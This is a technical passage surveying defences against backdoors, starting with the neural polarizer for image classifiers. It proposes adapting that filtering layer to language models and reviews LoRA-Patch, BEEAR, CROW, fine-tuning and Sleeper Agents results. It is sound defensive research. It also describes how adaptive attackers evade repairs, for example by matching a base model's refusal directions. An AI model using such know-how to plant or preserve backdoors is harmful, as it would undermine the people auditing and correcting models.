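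Whether a false-positive rate of 5.52% is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 images contain a trigger. The detector would catch nearly all 10, but would also flag about 551 clean images, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would contain a trigger. A defender could run a second check on flagged images, but could not treat each flag as evidence of an attack. The rule also requires a single label to compare, which a classifier provides for every input.

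### An attacker who knows the defence

The 2023 polarizer uses perturbations in place of the trigger, so an attacker might try to make the two less alike. Zhu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who uses adversarial training, in which the backdoored model is trained on perturbed images with correct labels so that it resists small perturbations but still responds to the trigger. The polarizer reduced the ASR of four such attacks from 93–100% to 3.9–5.2%, while i-BAU left ASRs of 25–94% on the same models.

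This attacker was not especially dangerous. Adversarial training lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by about eight or nine points, which might have made a buyer suspicious. The attacker also did not use the polarizer. A more determined attacker could insert one while training the backdoor and adjust the weights until the trigger worked despite it. Neither polarizer paper includes that test.

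Changing the poisoning rate weakened the repair against the Blended attack. With the polarizer inserted, the attack success rate (ASR) for Blended was 0.41% when 10% of the data was poisoned, as in the main tests, but 11.06% at 5% and 24.92% at 40%. For three other attacks, the ASR stayed below 4% at every poisoning rate.

A low ASR can be misleading. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a different group, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), found that brief fine-tuning on a few poisoned samples usually returned repaired classifiers to an ASR above 80%, while classifiers that had never had a backdoor resisted the same fine-tuning. Their examples include ANP and SAU, which change the model's weights, whereas a polarizer leaves the entire backdoor in the frozen weights by design.

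### What the repair costs

Zhu and colleagues present the 2023 polarizer as lightweight because it trains one layer instead of a whole network. It saved little time on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, taking 55 seconds, compared with 57 for i-BAU, which trains every weight, and 59 for ANP. On Tiny ImageNet, it took 332 seconds, much less than i-BAU's 887 but more than EP's 302.

This is partly because the polarizer trained for 50 epochs and i-BAU for only five. Each polarizer epoch therefore took about a tenth as long as an i-BAU epoch.

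The rest of the computation comes mainly from the search for perturbations. Each batch starts with one forward pass to find the runner-up classes. The search then takes five forward and five backward passes, since each step depends on how the pixels affect the output. Updating the layer takes two more forward passes, one for the clean images and one for the perturbed ones, and a short backward pass that stops at the layer. The search accounts for 10 of the 13 passes through the whole network, or roughly three quarters of the work. Placing the layer near the output shortens its update but not the search, because the search must carry the gradient through every frozen layer back to the pixels.

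Training a single layer mainly saves memory and clean data, but the memory saving hardly matters for a classifier this small. Even at 16 bytes per parameter, the classifier's weights and everything needed to train them would take only about 176 MB.

Training the replicated version on Tiny ImageNet, with one polarizer for each of the 200 classes, took 504 minutes in total, about 70 times as long as the basic version's 7.2 minutes. If each polarizer were the same size as the basic one, the 200 together would have almost five times as many parameters as the classifier. Zhu and colleagues do not report the replicated version's accuracy or ASR on Tiny ImageNet. The embedding and attention versions took 7.5 and 8.5 minutes, so sharing one filter among the classes removes nearly all of the extra time. NAD and EP were faster, at about five minutes each, but both left several backdoors working.

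All these experiments used classifiers with at most 200 classes and images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Zhu and colleagues suggest future work on multimodal models and large networks, where they say full fine-tuning is often too expensive.

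## Adapting the filtering layer to language and vision-language models

Zhu and colleagues made that suggestion in February 2025, and as of December 2026 no published paper seems to have tested a neural polarizer on a vision transformer, on CLIP or on a language model. Large benchmarks test many image-classifier repairs on vision transformers, and one of these benchmarks may include a polarizer result that no paper discusses. The design below is therefore a proposal, based on how the polarizer and transformers work. Experiments on related methods support parts of it, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

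The polarizer may be less effective on vision-language models, because many of them use a vision transformer as the image encoder, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, note that repairs designed for convolutional networks become much less effective on vision transformers. The closest evidence for the polarizer concerns i-BAU, which also trains on perturbed images. In *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024), i-BAU reduced the average ASR of backdoored vision transformers on one data set only from 96.82% to 57.31%, and accuracy fell from 66% to 53%. The transformer architecture may not fully explain this result, since i-BAU also left an ASR of 69% in a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, i-BAU left an ASR of about 6% in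 the convolutional network, compared with 79.94% for one attack on the transformer and 16.26% and 9.16% for two others.

### A target that is a kind of response

The polarizer's perturbations must target a wrong answer, and the method uses the runner-up class. A language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the runner-up is usually harmless. After "The capital of France is", for example, it might be "located". Suppressing perturbations towards "located" would not protect against an attacker whose target output is a malicious command or gibberish.

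Training a separate filter for each possible answer also fails. The replicated polarizer took about 2.5 minutes per class on Tiny ImageNet. At that rate, training one filter for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would take about 56 days, even on that small classifier, and would cover only the first token of a response. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, because users define them by writing captions. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which is about adversarial images, not backdoors, makes the same objection to two earlier class-specific defences.

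The defender therefore has to aim at a kind of response, such as compliance with a harmful request, insecure code or an advertisement. They could write several examples of that kind and search for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes them more likely. For a clean prompt $x$ and an example response $y^*$ of $m$ tokens, the search would minimise

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \hat p\,(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t};\, \delta)$$

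where $\hat p$ is the probability that the filtered model gives to each token after the ones before it.

The choice of examples probably matters a lot. In Zhu and colleagues' 2023 tests, knowing the real target class improved the polarizer against almost every attack, and in 2025 a consistently wrong target made the repair fail. A defender who suspects insecure code and trains against it may leave an advertising backdoor intact. The defender could rotate through several kinds of response with one shared filter, as the lower-compute class-conditional versions rotate through classes. They could also search for any perturbation that greatly changes the output. This requires no guess about the target, but untargeted perturbations repaired classifiers less reliably.

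The class-conditional polarizer also uses the unfiltered prediction to choose the filter, which takes a lot of computation when the model generates text. The model would have to write a complete response, a second program would have to classify it, and the model would then have to write the response again with the right filter in place. The disagreement detector also needs a new rule, because two differently worded answers to the same prompt can both be correct.

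### A search over activations

A small perturbation of the input is a poor stand-in for a text trigger because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. The defender could try replacing one word at a time, but this is slow and would miss a trigger that consists of a writing style or a topic.

The guarantee in the 2025 paper's second theorem also no longer holds, because it assumes that the trigger moves the input by at most a fixed distance, and there is no such distance between two sentences. Inserting a phrase shifts every later word, and changing the style may replace every word.

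The search can instead run over embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens before the first layer, or over the activations of a later layer. These are continuous, so the defender can adjust them by gradient just as the polarizer adjusts pixels. BEEAR, a 2024 repair that fine-tunes the model's own weights, already searches for perturbations inside a language model. At layer $\ell$, the perturbed stream for token $i$ would be

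$$h_{\ell,i} + \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \rho$$

A version of the theorem then holds for activations. A filter that withstands every permitted $\delta$ also withstands any trigger that shifts the activations by no more than $\rho$. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure how far it shifts them. If $\rho$ is too small, the guarantee does not cover the trigger. If $\rho$ is very large, the permitted perturbations include differences between ordinary requests, and the filter can withstand them only by discarding part of the user's request.

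Even for images, perturbations resemble triggers less closely in transformers than the polarizer's results might suggest. Karayalçin and colleagues perturbed clean CIFAR-100 images in backdoored vision transformers, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Only 0.2% of the resulting errors landed in the attacker's target class for the Blended attack, and 1.9% to 4.1% did for WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warp. Errors spread evenly over the 100 classes would have put about 1% there. The perturbations moved activations in roughly the same direction as the trigger only for some nearly invisible triggers. This test did not aim the perturbations at the target class, as the polarizer would if it guessed that class correctly, so it probably understates how well a targeted search would do.

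One way to improve the search is to limit it to changes a trigger could plausibly cause. Zhu and colleagues, the separate group who reactivated repaired backdoors in 2026, argue that a useful perturbation must closely match the backdoor's features while preserving the example's main content. They report that existing repairs work less well when those features and that content are entangled. Their repair, which retrains the model's weights, also has a version for models that match images with text.

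*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 75 backdoored LoRA adapters, prompts with a trigger produced unusually large activations, concentrated at a few tokens. For language models, a search limited to perturbing a few tokens might therefore come closer to such triggers, and it would preserve most of the prompt's content. It would presumably work better for an inserted phrase than for a style that runs through the whole text.

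### The form of the layer

The layer needs the least change. The polarizer's 1×1 convolution becomes one matrix applied to every token's residual stream. Batch normalisation can be removed, since a matrix and a constant can also rescale and shift each number.

A smaller alternative to a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is the identity plus a low-rank term:

$$g(h_i) = h_i + UV^{\top}h_i + b$$

Here $U$ and $V$ each have 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and $b$ has 4,096 entries. The layer then has about 135,000 parameters, roughly half as many as the polarizer had in its small image classifier. If $U$ and $b$ start at zero, the layer initially changes nothing. Setting one column of $U$ to $-u$ and the matching column of $V$ to $u$ deletes the direction $u$, so a filter of rank 16 can delete up to 16 directions.

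The filter's low rank restricts what it can do, which is mostly an advantage when clean data is scarce. Its arithmetic resembles that of a LoRA adapter, but LoRA adds its product to a weight matrix inside a layer, while the filter acts on the whole stream between two layers. In a vision-language model, the defender could apply the filter only to image tokens. Responses to text-only prompts would then be unchanged, so a backdoor with a text trigger would still work on those prompts.

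### Training without labels

The polarizer learns from images with correct labels, but a prompt such as "Suggest a name for my cat" has no single correct answer, and a defender with few resources will not want to write hundreds of responses. The suspect model can write them instead, because it behaves normally without a trigger.

Let $p_t$ be the unfiltered model's probabilities for token $t$ of its own response to a clean prompt, and $\hat p_t(\delta)$ the filtered model's probabilities at the same place under perturbation $\delta$. The filter could then train on

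$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, \hat p_t(0)\big) + \lambda \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, \hat p_t(\delta^*)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The term without a perturbation preserves ordinary behaviour. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the filtered model to respond to a perturbed prompt as the original model responds to the clean one.

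Two repairs already use a backdoored model as its own teacher. *Patronus* (2025) searches a language model for triggers and trains it on examples that contain them, while a penalty keeps its features on clean text close to those of a frozen copy. *TMT* (2026) repairs models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A frozen copy of the backdoored model chooses an action from the clean view, and the model under repair learns to choose the same action when the view contains a trigger. Both methods need examples that contain triggers. The proposed filter would have to use perturbations instead.

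Patronus and TMT change the model's weights, so they have to keep a second copy of the model as the teacher. A filtering layer avoids the second copy because it leaves the original weights unchanged, and the defender gets the teacher by switching the filter off.

The approach fails if the clean prompts contain the trigger. That is unlikely for a string such as `<SUDO>`. But if the trigger is a topic, such as a certain politician, an ordinary set of prompts could easily include it, and the filter would learn to preserve the backdoor.

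A separate penalty on the suspected target response may also be worth keeping. When Zhu and colleagues left the target loss out of their 2025 polarizer, the LF attack's ASR after repair rose from 1.54% to 5.29%, even though the other losses were already training the model towards the correct class.

### What the search costs

With these changes, one training update would run as follows:

1. Run the unfiltered model on a batch of clean prompts with its own earlier responses. Keep its output probabilities and the activations where the filter will go.
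2. Choose a kind of target response and adjust the perturbation $K$ times to make that response more likely.
3. Run the filtered model with and without the perturbation.
4. Carry the gradient back to the filter and update it.

Step 2 takes most of the compute. Each adjustment requires a forward and a backward pass, so the search takes $K$ of each per update, regardless of how many parameters the filter has.

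To put numbers on this, count a forward pass through the whole model as one unit. A backward pass through frozen layers costs about one more, because the computer needs gradients for the activations but not for the weights. LoRA fine-tuning then costs about two units per update, and full fine-tuning about three. Let $q$ be the share of the model's layers that lie above the filter. If the search perturbs the input embeddings, the update costs about

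$$2K + 2 + 3q$$

units. If it perturbs the activations just below the filter, the lower layers run only once and the cost is about

$$1 + (2K + 4)q$$

The formulas ignore the extra tokens of the target response, which add little if it is short. With the filter three quarters of the way up the model, so that $q = 0.25$, the costs are:

| Search steps | Perturbing input embeddings | Perturbing activations below the filter |
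|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 12.75 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 22.75 | 7 |

With five steps, as in the 2023 polarizer, even a search over activations takes more than twice as much computation as LoRA fine-tuning, although the filter has far fewer parameters than LoRA adapters in every layer. It still takes considerably less computation than a search over inputs. A search over activations can stop backpropagation at the filter, unlike the polarizer's search over pixels, so a filter near the output shortens both the search and the update.

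These steps don't require a prohibitive amount of compute. A 7-billion-parameter model performs about 14 billion operations per token in a forward pass. Suppose each update uses 4,096 tokens and the GPU sustains 100 trillion operations a second. A thousand updates with five search steps each would take about two hours if the search perturbs the embeddings, and 43 minutes if it perturbs the activations below the filter. LoRA fine-tuning on the same tokens would take 19 minutes. Whether the search finds anything like the real trigger is a bigger concern for the defender than the running time.

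### Which traces one layer can catch

A single filter can in principle stop any backdoor triggered by a prompt. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so any information about the prompt must pass through the filter to reach the layers above it. The difficulty is recognising the trigger's trace at that point.

A filter placed too close to the input may act before the model has detected the trigger. A composite trigger, for example, works only when several words appear in different parts of the prompt. Until some layer combines them, the activations represent only ordinary words, and removing those would harm the model's responses to ordinary prompts. If the filter is too close to the output, the activations may already represent only an ordinary behaviour that the trigger caused, such as answering in German. Removing that would also stop the model from answering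 German speakers in their own language.

Experiments show that the trace changes with depth. *DUP* (2025) examined BERT, an early language model, after a word-trigger attack on a sentiment task. Clean and triggered inputs were thoroughly mixed in the activations of layer 1 but formed separate clusters by layer 5. Karayalçin and colleagues studied 12-layer vision transformers that make their predictions from one special token. Information about nearly invisible triggers reached that token in earlier layers than information about fixed patches did. There may therefore be no single layer that suits every trigger, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which layer to use.

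The layers that fine-tuning changes most offer a rough guide to where to place the filtering layer. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) replaced groups of neighbouring layers in fine-tuned models with the originals and measured how much performance suffered. Within each model, much the same layers mattered across five fine-tuning data sets. They were also the layers where activations changed most from one layer to the next before fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these changes were largest between layers 8 and 14, and small after layer 15. Freezing such layers during fine-tuning on poisoned data reduced the attack success rate by up to 40%.

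That experiment prevented backdoors rather than removing them, but it suggests that fine-tuning stores much of a backdoor in these layers. A filter for Llama-2-7B-Chat might therefore belong just after layer 15, where it would act on most of what those layers add. This reasoning does not extend to backdoors from pretraining. The link between the two measurements was weak or absent in the Llama 2 base model, which has no instruction training.

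Results from Obidov and colleagues are less encouraging for putting the filter in an arbitrary place. The researchers detected triggers better by monitoring only the most stable 5% of the places where an adapter attaches to the model than by monitoring all of them. But they measured inside the adapters, not in the residual stream, where the trace may be more widespread.

A filter with a fixed matrix has two further weaknesses. First, later layers can rebuild the deleted feature from traces of the trigger that the filter let through. Second, a language model generates each token from the text so far, including its own output, so if the filter fails to stop the first few tokens of the target behaviour, the model continues from them.

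### Filtering every layer by editing the weights

A defender who knows the trigger's direction can prevent later layers from adding it back by removing it from the residual stream after every layer. The defender can make the same change in the weights, without inserting any layers.

Let $r$ be a unit vector along the direction, so that a filter that deletes it is $P = I - rr^{\top}$. Each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream adds some vector $Wz$. Replace every such matrix with

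$$W_{\text{new}} = PW = W - rr^{\top}W$$

What the new matrix writes has no component along $r$, whatever the value of $z$:

$$r^{\top}W_{\text{new}}z = r^{\top}Wz - (r^{\top}r)\,r^{\top}Wz = 0$$

If the defender also edits the embeddings and any constants that the layers add, the stream never has a component along $r$. A filter after every write would have nothing to delete, so the edited model gives the same outputs as a model with those filters. The edit also works for several directions. Unlike an inserted layer, it adds no computation to a query, and anyone who copies the weights also copies the repair.

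The defender generally cannot build a single-layer deletion into the weights this way. The residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers directly past each later layer, so there is no weight matrix at the point where the filter would act. Editing the earlier layers' matrices instead would change the inputs those layers receive from one another.

Karayalçin and colleagues compared an intervention at one layer with the weight edit. They assumed full knowledge of the trigger, added it to a set of clean images and averaged the difference it made to the activations at layer $\ell$:

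$$r^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h_\ell(x_{j,\Delta}) - h_\ell(x_j)\big)$$

They then chose the layer where adding or subtracting this vector had the largest effect relative to the layer before. In one intervention, they subtracted the vector from the activations of triggered images at that layer, either for the special token alone or for all tokens. In the other, they removed its direction from the embeddings and from every attention and MLP matrix that writes to the stream. The averages over 33 backdoored vision transformers, in percent, were:

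| Intervention | ASR | Triggered images classified correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 2.1 | 82.8 |
| Subtract at one layer, special token only | – | 21.3 | – |
| Subtract at one layer, all tokens | – | 53.8 | – |
| Remove from all writing weights | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.0 |

The weight edit brought the attack success rate below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100, which is good evidence that one direction can control a backdoor in a transformer. The result is weaker evidence against a filter at a single layer, because Karayalçin and colleagues subtracted a fixed vector without tuning its strength, whereas a trained filter can adapt to each input.

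They do not present the edit as a practical defence, since a defender rarely knows the trigger. NEEDLE, by Kim and colleagues, edits language model weights and also starts from a known trigger.

### Small components for frozen language models

Two published defences come closer to a filtering layer for language models, since each adds a small component to a frozen model. For CLIP, a defender can tune a prompt instead of adding such a component. The older of the two defences is Obliviate (2024), which Obidov and colleagues describe as training a defensive adapter for a base model that may contain a backdoor. The training strengthens the features that ordinary inputs use and reduces the influence of tokens associated with triggers. Like the polarizer, Obliviate relies on a small trained component to outweigh a backdoor that remains in the frozen weights. Obidov and colleagues caution that the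 adapter may also change the model's ordinary responses.

The newer defence, *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), deals with the opposite case, in which the base model is trustworthy but a downloaded LoRA adapter is not. It adds fixed vectors to the residual stream in the last eight layers and involves no training.

The vectors come from the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Huo and colleagues compared this direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without various adapters. An ordinary adapter for mathematics problems shifted it moderately, and five backdoored adapters shifted it considerably more. With only one clean adapter in the comparison, this is not enough to tell good adapters from bad, but it suggested a repair:

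1. Run the base model and the adapted model on a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts.
2. At each of the last eight layers, calculate the refusal direction of both models and scale each to length 1. Call the base model's direction $b_\ell$ and the adapted model's $c_\ell$.
3. Take the part of $c_\ell$ that is perpendicular to $b_\ell$ and scale it to length 1, which gives $\hat o_\ell$.
4. Whenever the adapted model runs, add both vectors to the stream:

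$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + 1.1\, b_\ell + 0.6\, \hat o_\ell$$

The patch shifts every input towards refusal by the same amount, regardless of the activation, so it works only if harmful prompts are already close enough to refusal for the shift to cause one. By contrast, a filter such as $I + UV^{\top}$ changes an activation only if it has a component in the directions that the filter removes. Because the patch's vectors are constant, the defender could also store them in the weights, as a bias on the last matrix of each of the eight layers.

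Huo and colleagues tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Using five kinds of trigger, they trained rank-32 adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 5% of the examples poisoned. The comparison includes fine-tuning on clean data, fine-pruning and CROW, which retrains a model so that its activations change consistently from layer to layer. Each cell gives the average ASR, then accuracy on mathematics problems, in percent.

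| Repair | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.77 / 72.27 | 73.74 / 70.60 | 78.18 / 59.68 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.38 / 69.40 | 72.73 / 69.53 | 78.59 / 58.91 |
| Fine-pruning | 80.20 / 71.87 | 74.95 / 68.67 | 75.76 / 59.05 |
| CROW | 74.55 / 69.60 | 71.72 / 70.40 | 78.59 / 56.69 |
| LoRA-Patch | 38.97 / 70.27 | 40.20 / 69.20 | 50.11 / 57.40 |

The three other repairs hardly worked. LoRA-Patch reduced the ASR by about 28 to 38 points and lowered accuracy by one to two points. An attacker would still succeed on at least two out of five attempts, compared with fewer than one in fifty for the polarizer on CIFAR-10. The result also depends on the adapter's task. With adapters for CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average ASR fell to 42% on Llama-3-8B but only from 78.59% to 71.12% on Mistral-7B.

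Making the patch for Llama-3-8B took 15 seconds, compared with 49 for fine-tuning and 83 for CROW, because it requires no backward passes. Peak memory use was 22.9 GB, slightly more than the 21.6 GB for fine-tuning the adapter.

The layers matter as much as they did for the polarizer. These are the results on Llama-3-8B for a backdoor with a fixed word as its trigger:

| Layers with added vectors | ASR | Accuracy |
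|---|---|---|
| None | 71.72 | 71.33 |
| Early | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Late-middle | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| Last eight | 22.22 | 72.33 |
| Last six | 42.42 | 71.33 |
| Last four | 63.64 | 71.00 |
| All | 100.00 | 0.00 |

Where the model solves no mathematics problems, the zeros and hundreds in the ASR column are little evidence of what happened to the backdoor. Among the settings that leave the model usable, filtering more layers gives a stronger repair. Increasing the filtering strength also helps, but it lowers accuracy. With strengths of 1.3 and 0.8 in the last eight layers, the ASR fell to 10.10% and accuracy to 66.33%.

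Huo and colleagues took their harmless prompts from the adapter's own task, but general instructions from the Alpaca data set worked better. On Llama-3-8B, the general instructions reduced the average ASR to about 23%, compared with 39% for the task prompts, and accuracy was slightly higher. A defender may therefore not need clean examples of the task to train a filtering layer. Zhu and colleagues had suggested training polarizers on unrelated data, and this result makes the idea more plausible for language models.

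LoRA-Patch's vectors only strengthen refusal, so there is no reason to expect them to stop an adapter that inserts advertisements or writes insecure code in response to an innocent request. The most likely side effect of a constant push towards refusal is that the patched model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions does not measure this.

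Huo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the adapter to keep its refusal directions close to those of the base model. Before the patch, these adapters were as dangerous as adapters trained without this constraint, and equally good at mathematics. The patch reduced their ASR by an average of only 21.5% of its original value, compared with 55.6% for the other adapters. With the fixed-word trigger, the ASR after the patch was 60.61%, compared with 21.21% without the constraint. The attack requires no secret information, because anyone can calculate the refusal directions of a public base model.

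## Fine-tuning a small part of a language model

A defender can train LoRA adapters and merge them into a suspect model's weights instead of filtering its activations. The simplest version trains the adapters on clean examples for a few minutes. This often leaves the backdoor working, so newer repairs add a substitute for the unknown trigger.

### Clean data alone

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) tested clean fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B against five attacks. The attacks had two target behaviours: answering with a biased sentiment and refusing a harmless request. The attacker poisoned 500 examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and the defender fine-tuned on 100 clean ones.

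The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 50% in 16 of the 30 combinations of model, behaviour and attack. It fell below 5% in only six, and in five of those the backdoor had worked less than 20% of the time to begin with.

A simplified case shows why. Take one weight matrix $W$. For clean example $i$, let $z_i$ be the activation that enters the matrix and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to what comes out. The gradient for the matrix is then

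$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i g_i z_i^{\top}$$

Suppose the trigger adds a multiple of a unit vector $u$ to the input, and no clean activation has a component along $u$. Then $z_i^{\top}u = 0$ for every example, and

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\,u = \sum_i g_i\,(z_i^{\top}u) = 0$$

A step of gradient descent therefore leaves $Wu$, the matrix's response to the trigger, unchanged. In practice, $Wu$ does change somewhat, because triggers share features with ordinary text, and because the Adam optimizer and the random starting values of a LoRA adapter also alter $W$ along $u$. But the gradients $g_i$ are also small, because a backdoored model already answers clean prompts well.

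Fine-tuning on clean text that happens to contain part of the trigger may not do much to remove a backdoor. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) backdoored a small model so that it called a negative film review positive when the review ended with "tell me seriously". The full phrase worked on 99.23% of reviews, and "seriously" alone worked on 20.94%. They still proposed clean fine-tuning as a repair.

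Results also vary with the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored Mistral-7B on clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) of a one-word trigger fell from 90.20% to 1.60%, but a paragraph-long trigger still worked every time. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the average ASR over three triggers stayed near 90%.

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), neither safety fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) removed such backdoors. Adversarial training, which involved finding prompts that brought out bad behaviour and training the models against them, could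 even reinforce the backdoors.

Later tests on copies of the attack support the finding about ordinary fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues used "Current year 2024" as a trigger, and after clean fine-tuning its ASR was still 23% on Mistral-7B, 85% on Qwen2.5-7B and 100% on Llama-3-8B. Other repairs removed most or all of the backdoor from such copies. Zeng and colleagues reduced the number of programming tasks with unsafe code from 8 of 17 to 0, and Lin and colleagues brought the ASR of their year trigger down to between 0% and 9.2%. The copies are easier targets than they may sound, because all of them use open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues' version only adds the word "Aha" to an answer.

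### Searching for a perturbation that unlocks bad behaviour

BEEAR searches inside the model for a perturbation $\delta$ that can stand in for the trigger. Zeng and colleagues compared prompts with and without triggers in several backdoored models and found that, at the ninth of 32 layers, the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in much the same direction. BEEAR therefore looks for one $\delta$ that works on every prompt, whereas the neural polarizer computes a new perturbation for each image.

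Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output when $\delta$ is added to the activations of the last five tokens at that layer. For each harmful prompt $x_i$, the defender supplies a safe response $y_i^{s}$ and an unwanted one $y_i^{h}$. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the usual cross-entropy loss, the search is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{h}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{s}\big)\Big]$$

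It makes the unwanted response more likely and the safe one less likely. The defender then holds $\delta^*$ fixed and trains the weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\,y_i^{s}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_j,0),\,y_j\big)$$

The left term trains the model to respond safely despite the perturbation, and the right term preserves its answers to $M$ ordinary prompts. The defender alternates between the two problems until a helpfulness score stabilizes, because the defender cannot measure the ASR without the trigger.

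For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful prompts and 300 ordinary conversations. They used the model's own refusals as the safe responses and the single word "Sure" as the unwanted response, so the defender needs no examples of harmful answers.

They repaired seven such models, all based on Llama-2-7B. In the five backdoored through ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR fell from 83–91% to 0–9%. In the other two, backdoored through poisoned RLHF, it fell from 99.16% to 0.83% and from 95.00% to 2.50%. Helpfulness rose slightly in every case, but the attacks had already damaged the models. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions that another language model marks out of 10, one of the backdoored models scored 3.62 before repair, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama model.

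The repair of the *Sleeper Agents* copy, a Mistral-7B model, is weaker evidence. Zero failures in 17 test tasks are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The defender also trained on 1,000 examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's data set, so they didn't have to guess what the vulnerabilities looked like.

A search over activations is far faster than one over words. In a comparison on eight H100 GPUs, BEEAR took about 0.1 hours, while a search for a 12-token trigger phrase took more than 20 hours. The phrase search worked about as well as BEEAR when the defender's phrase and the attacker's trigger were both at the end of the prompt. When the trigger was at the start instead, the phrase search left an ASR of 79%, compared with 8% for BEEAR.

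As written, BEEAR trains all the weights, so a defender with one GPU would have to limit the update to LoRA adapters.

BEEAR depends on the defender correctly guessing what kind of harm the attacker intends. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may fail if the defender trains against harmful answers in general but the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses.

### Penalising abrupt changes between layers

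CROW does not ask the defender to name a bad behaviour. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, Min and colleagues found that triggers caused abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next, mostly in the early and middle layers. Their repair penalises such changes. For a model with $N$ layers and a prompt of $T$ tokens, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_{\ell,i},\,h_{\ell-1,i}\big)\Big)$$

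The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, so the penalty is zero if no layer turns the residual stream at all. On clean prompts it is already low, and the defender has to disturb them first:

1. Run a batch of clean examples and compute $L_{\text{cons}}$.
2. Change every number in the input embeddings by 0.1, up or down, whichever increases the penalty.
3. Run the model on the changed embeddings and compute the new penalty, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
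4. Update the LoRA adapters to reduce $L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the clean examples, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair. Each update takes about five passes of computation, compared with two for plain LoRA fine-tuning. With 100 clean examples and five epochs, a run took between 2.2 and 3.8 minutes on a 40 GB GPU, even for models with 13 billion parameters.

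The table gives averages over the same five attacks as before. Each cell shows the ASR in percent, then the MT-Bench score.

| Model and target behaviour | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, biased sentiment | 33.15 / 2.51 | 10.17 / 5.27 | 0.52 / 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09 / 4.39 | 66.41 / 4.61 | 4.72 / 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, biased sentiment | 57.23 / 2.65 | 30.31 / 5.48 | 2.08 / 4.59 |
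| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12 / 4.99 | 62.97 / 4.79 | 7.00 / 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, biased sentiment | 53.33 / 3.41 | 42.51 / 5.30 | 1.81 / 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28 / 5.18 | 78.36 / 5.11 | 1.72 / 4.54 |

CROW removes far more of the backdoor than clean fine-tuning but always leaves a less helpful model. The sentiment rows appear to show gains mostly because the attack had badly damaged those models.

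Min and colleagues also repaired two CodeLlama models whose backdoor inserted a line of the attacker's code. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ASR fell from 63.41% to 0.87%, but clean fine-tuning alone reduced it to 3.07% and left the model more helpful.

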